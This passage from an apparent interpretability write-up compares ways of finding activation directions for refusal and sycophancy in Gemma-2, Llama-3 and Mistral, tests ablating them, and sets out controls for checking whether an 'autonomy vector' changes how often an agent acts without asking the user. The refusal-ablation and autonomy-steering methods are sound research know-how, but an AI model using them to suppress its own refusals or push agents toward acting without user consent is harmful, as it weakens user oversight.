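| Gemma-2, refusal | Refusal rose by 3 points | Less refusal |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Less sycophancy | No effect |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | No reduction | No reduction at three of four training checkpoints |

The experimenter reports AUROCs of at least 0.91 throughout but also lists 0.49 for Mistral's mean-difference direction, so that direction may not have detected refusal. In the other cases, removing a direction that both predicted and steered the behaviour did not always suppress the behaviour. Neither method of finding directions was always better.

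The experimenter suspects that some mean differences contain an irrelevant component, such as a difference in formality between the two sets of prompts. To test this, they removed the direction along which examples of the same class vary most, then recomputed the mean difference. In Gemma-2, ablating the corrected direction reduced refusal by 17 points, whereas ablating the original had raised it by 3. In Llama-3, the correction made the refusal result slightly worse and hardly changed the sycophancy direction.

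This correction adjusts for variation within the classes, so it moves the mean difference a little towards a probe. Sadeghi and Becker found that the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference, which seems to conflict with this. But they also found that in Gemma-3 the mean difference contains a large component that neither detects nor steers, and that directions between the mean difference and the probe steered slightly better. The two results are compatible if removing one dominant source of noise helps but adjusting for every source overcorrects.

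The experimenter turned this into a rule that uses the original mean difference for ablation if its cosine with the corrected one is at least 0.80, and the corrected one otherwise. The rule found all 17 directions that suppressed a behaviour and flagged the five cases without one. However, the experimenter chose the threshold using the same 22 cases, which cover only two behaviours.

A model may use a direction even if ablating it does not change the behaviour. Later layers may rebuild the missing signal from other information, which is known as self-repair. Two signals may also each be enough to produce the behaviour. If an agent asks the user whenever signal A or signal B is high, removing A has no effect while B is high.

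A successful ablation can also be misleading. Suppose the component along u is between 48 and 52 on all normal prompts. Setting it to zero removes this variation but also shifts every activation by about 50, which could disrupt the model. Setting it to its average of 50 removes the same variation and shifts each activation by at most 2.

### Testing a causal claim

To test whether the autonomy vector controls how often an agent acts without asking, the experimenter should first choose the layer and steering strength on separate scenarios.

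| Step | Test | Result that would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add the autonomy vector, and separately 20 random vectors | The autonomy vector has a larger effect than all 20 |
| 2 | Add the mean difference | The autonomy vector does at least as well, or the mean difference replaces it |
| 3 | Repeat both comparisons at equal side effects | The ranking stays the same |
| 4 | Add and subtract the vector | The agent acts alone more often with one sign and less often with the other |
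| 5 | Remove the vector's component from the unsteered agent | The agent acts alone less often, and removing random directions has less effect |
| 6 | Measure other traits, errors in tool calls and completed tasks | These change much less than the rate of acting alone |

If the autonomy vector were no better than a random one, it would beat all 20 random vectors with a probability of 1/21, or about 5%. Random vectors are a necessary control because some decisions change when almost any vector is added. In the abstention experiment with Qwen, a random direction produced an effect of 9 points, compared with 30 for the mean difference. A stricter control is to swap HIGH and LOW at random within Yap's pairs, refit the probe and decode its weights. The resulting vectors go through the same SAE and regression but contain no consistent information about the trait.

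Because side effects grow approximately with the square of α, they are easy to match approximately. If a vector has a side effect of 0.008 at α = 1 and the target is 0.002, the experimenter should start near α = 0.5 and then measure again. For agents, the experimenter should match the rate of invalid tool calls on tasks unrelated to autonomy, as well as the side effect on neutral sentences, because a vector may leave ordinary text intact but break the format of tool calls.

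Testing steering with both signs requires a baseline rate that can move up or down. In Yap's baseline, the agent asked the user in 46% of runs, so steering could raise or lower that rate. If the agent had asked in only 2% of runs, a failure to lower the rate further would be weak evidence that the direction does not steer.

After ablating the direction, the experimenter can fit new probes in later layers. If these probes still predict the agent's choice, the model may have rebuilt the signal or used another route, and ablating the direction at several layers at once would be a reasonable next test. Measuring off-target effects requires outcomes that can vary independently, unlike Yap's autonomy and deference proxies.

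These tests need more runs per condition than Yap used. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 46% to 26% in the share of runs with questions, each condition needs about 90 runs. With 20 random vectors, the first control would require 1,800 runs, as many as Yap's whole experiment. Judging by the cost of that study, an independent researcher should still be able to afford the full sequence of tests.
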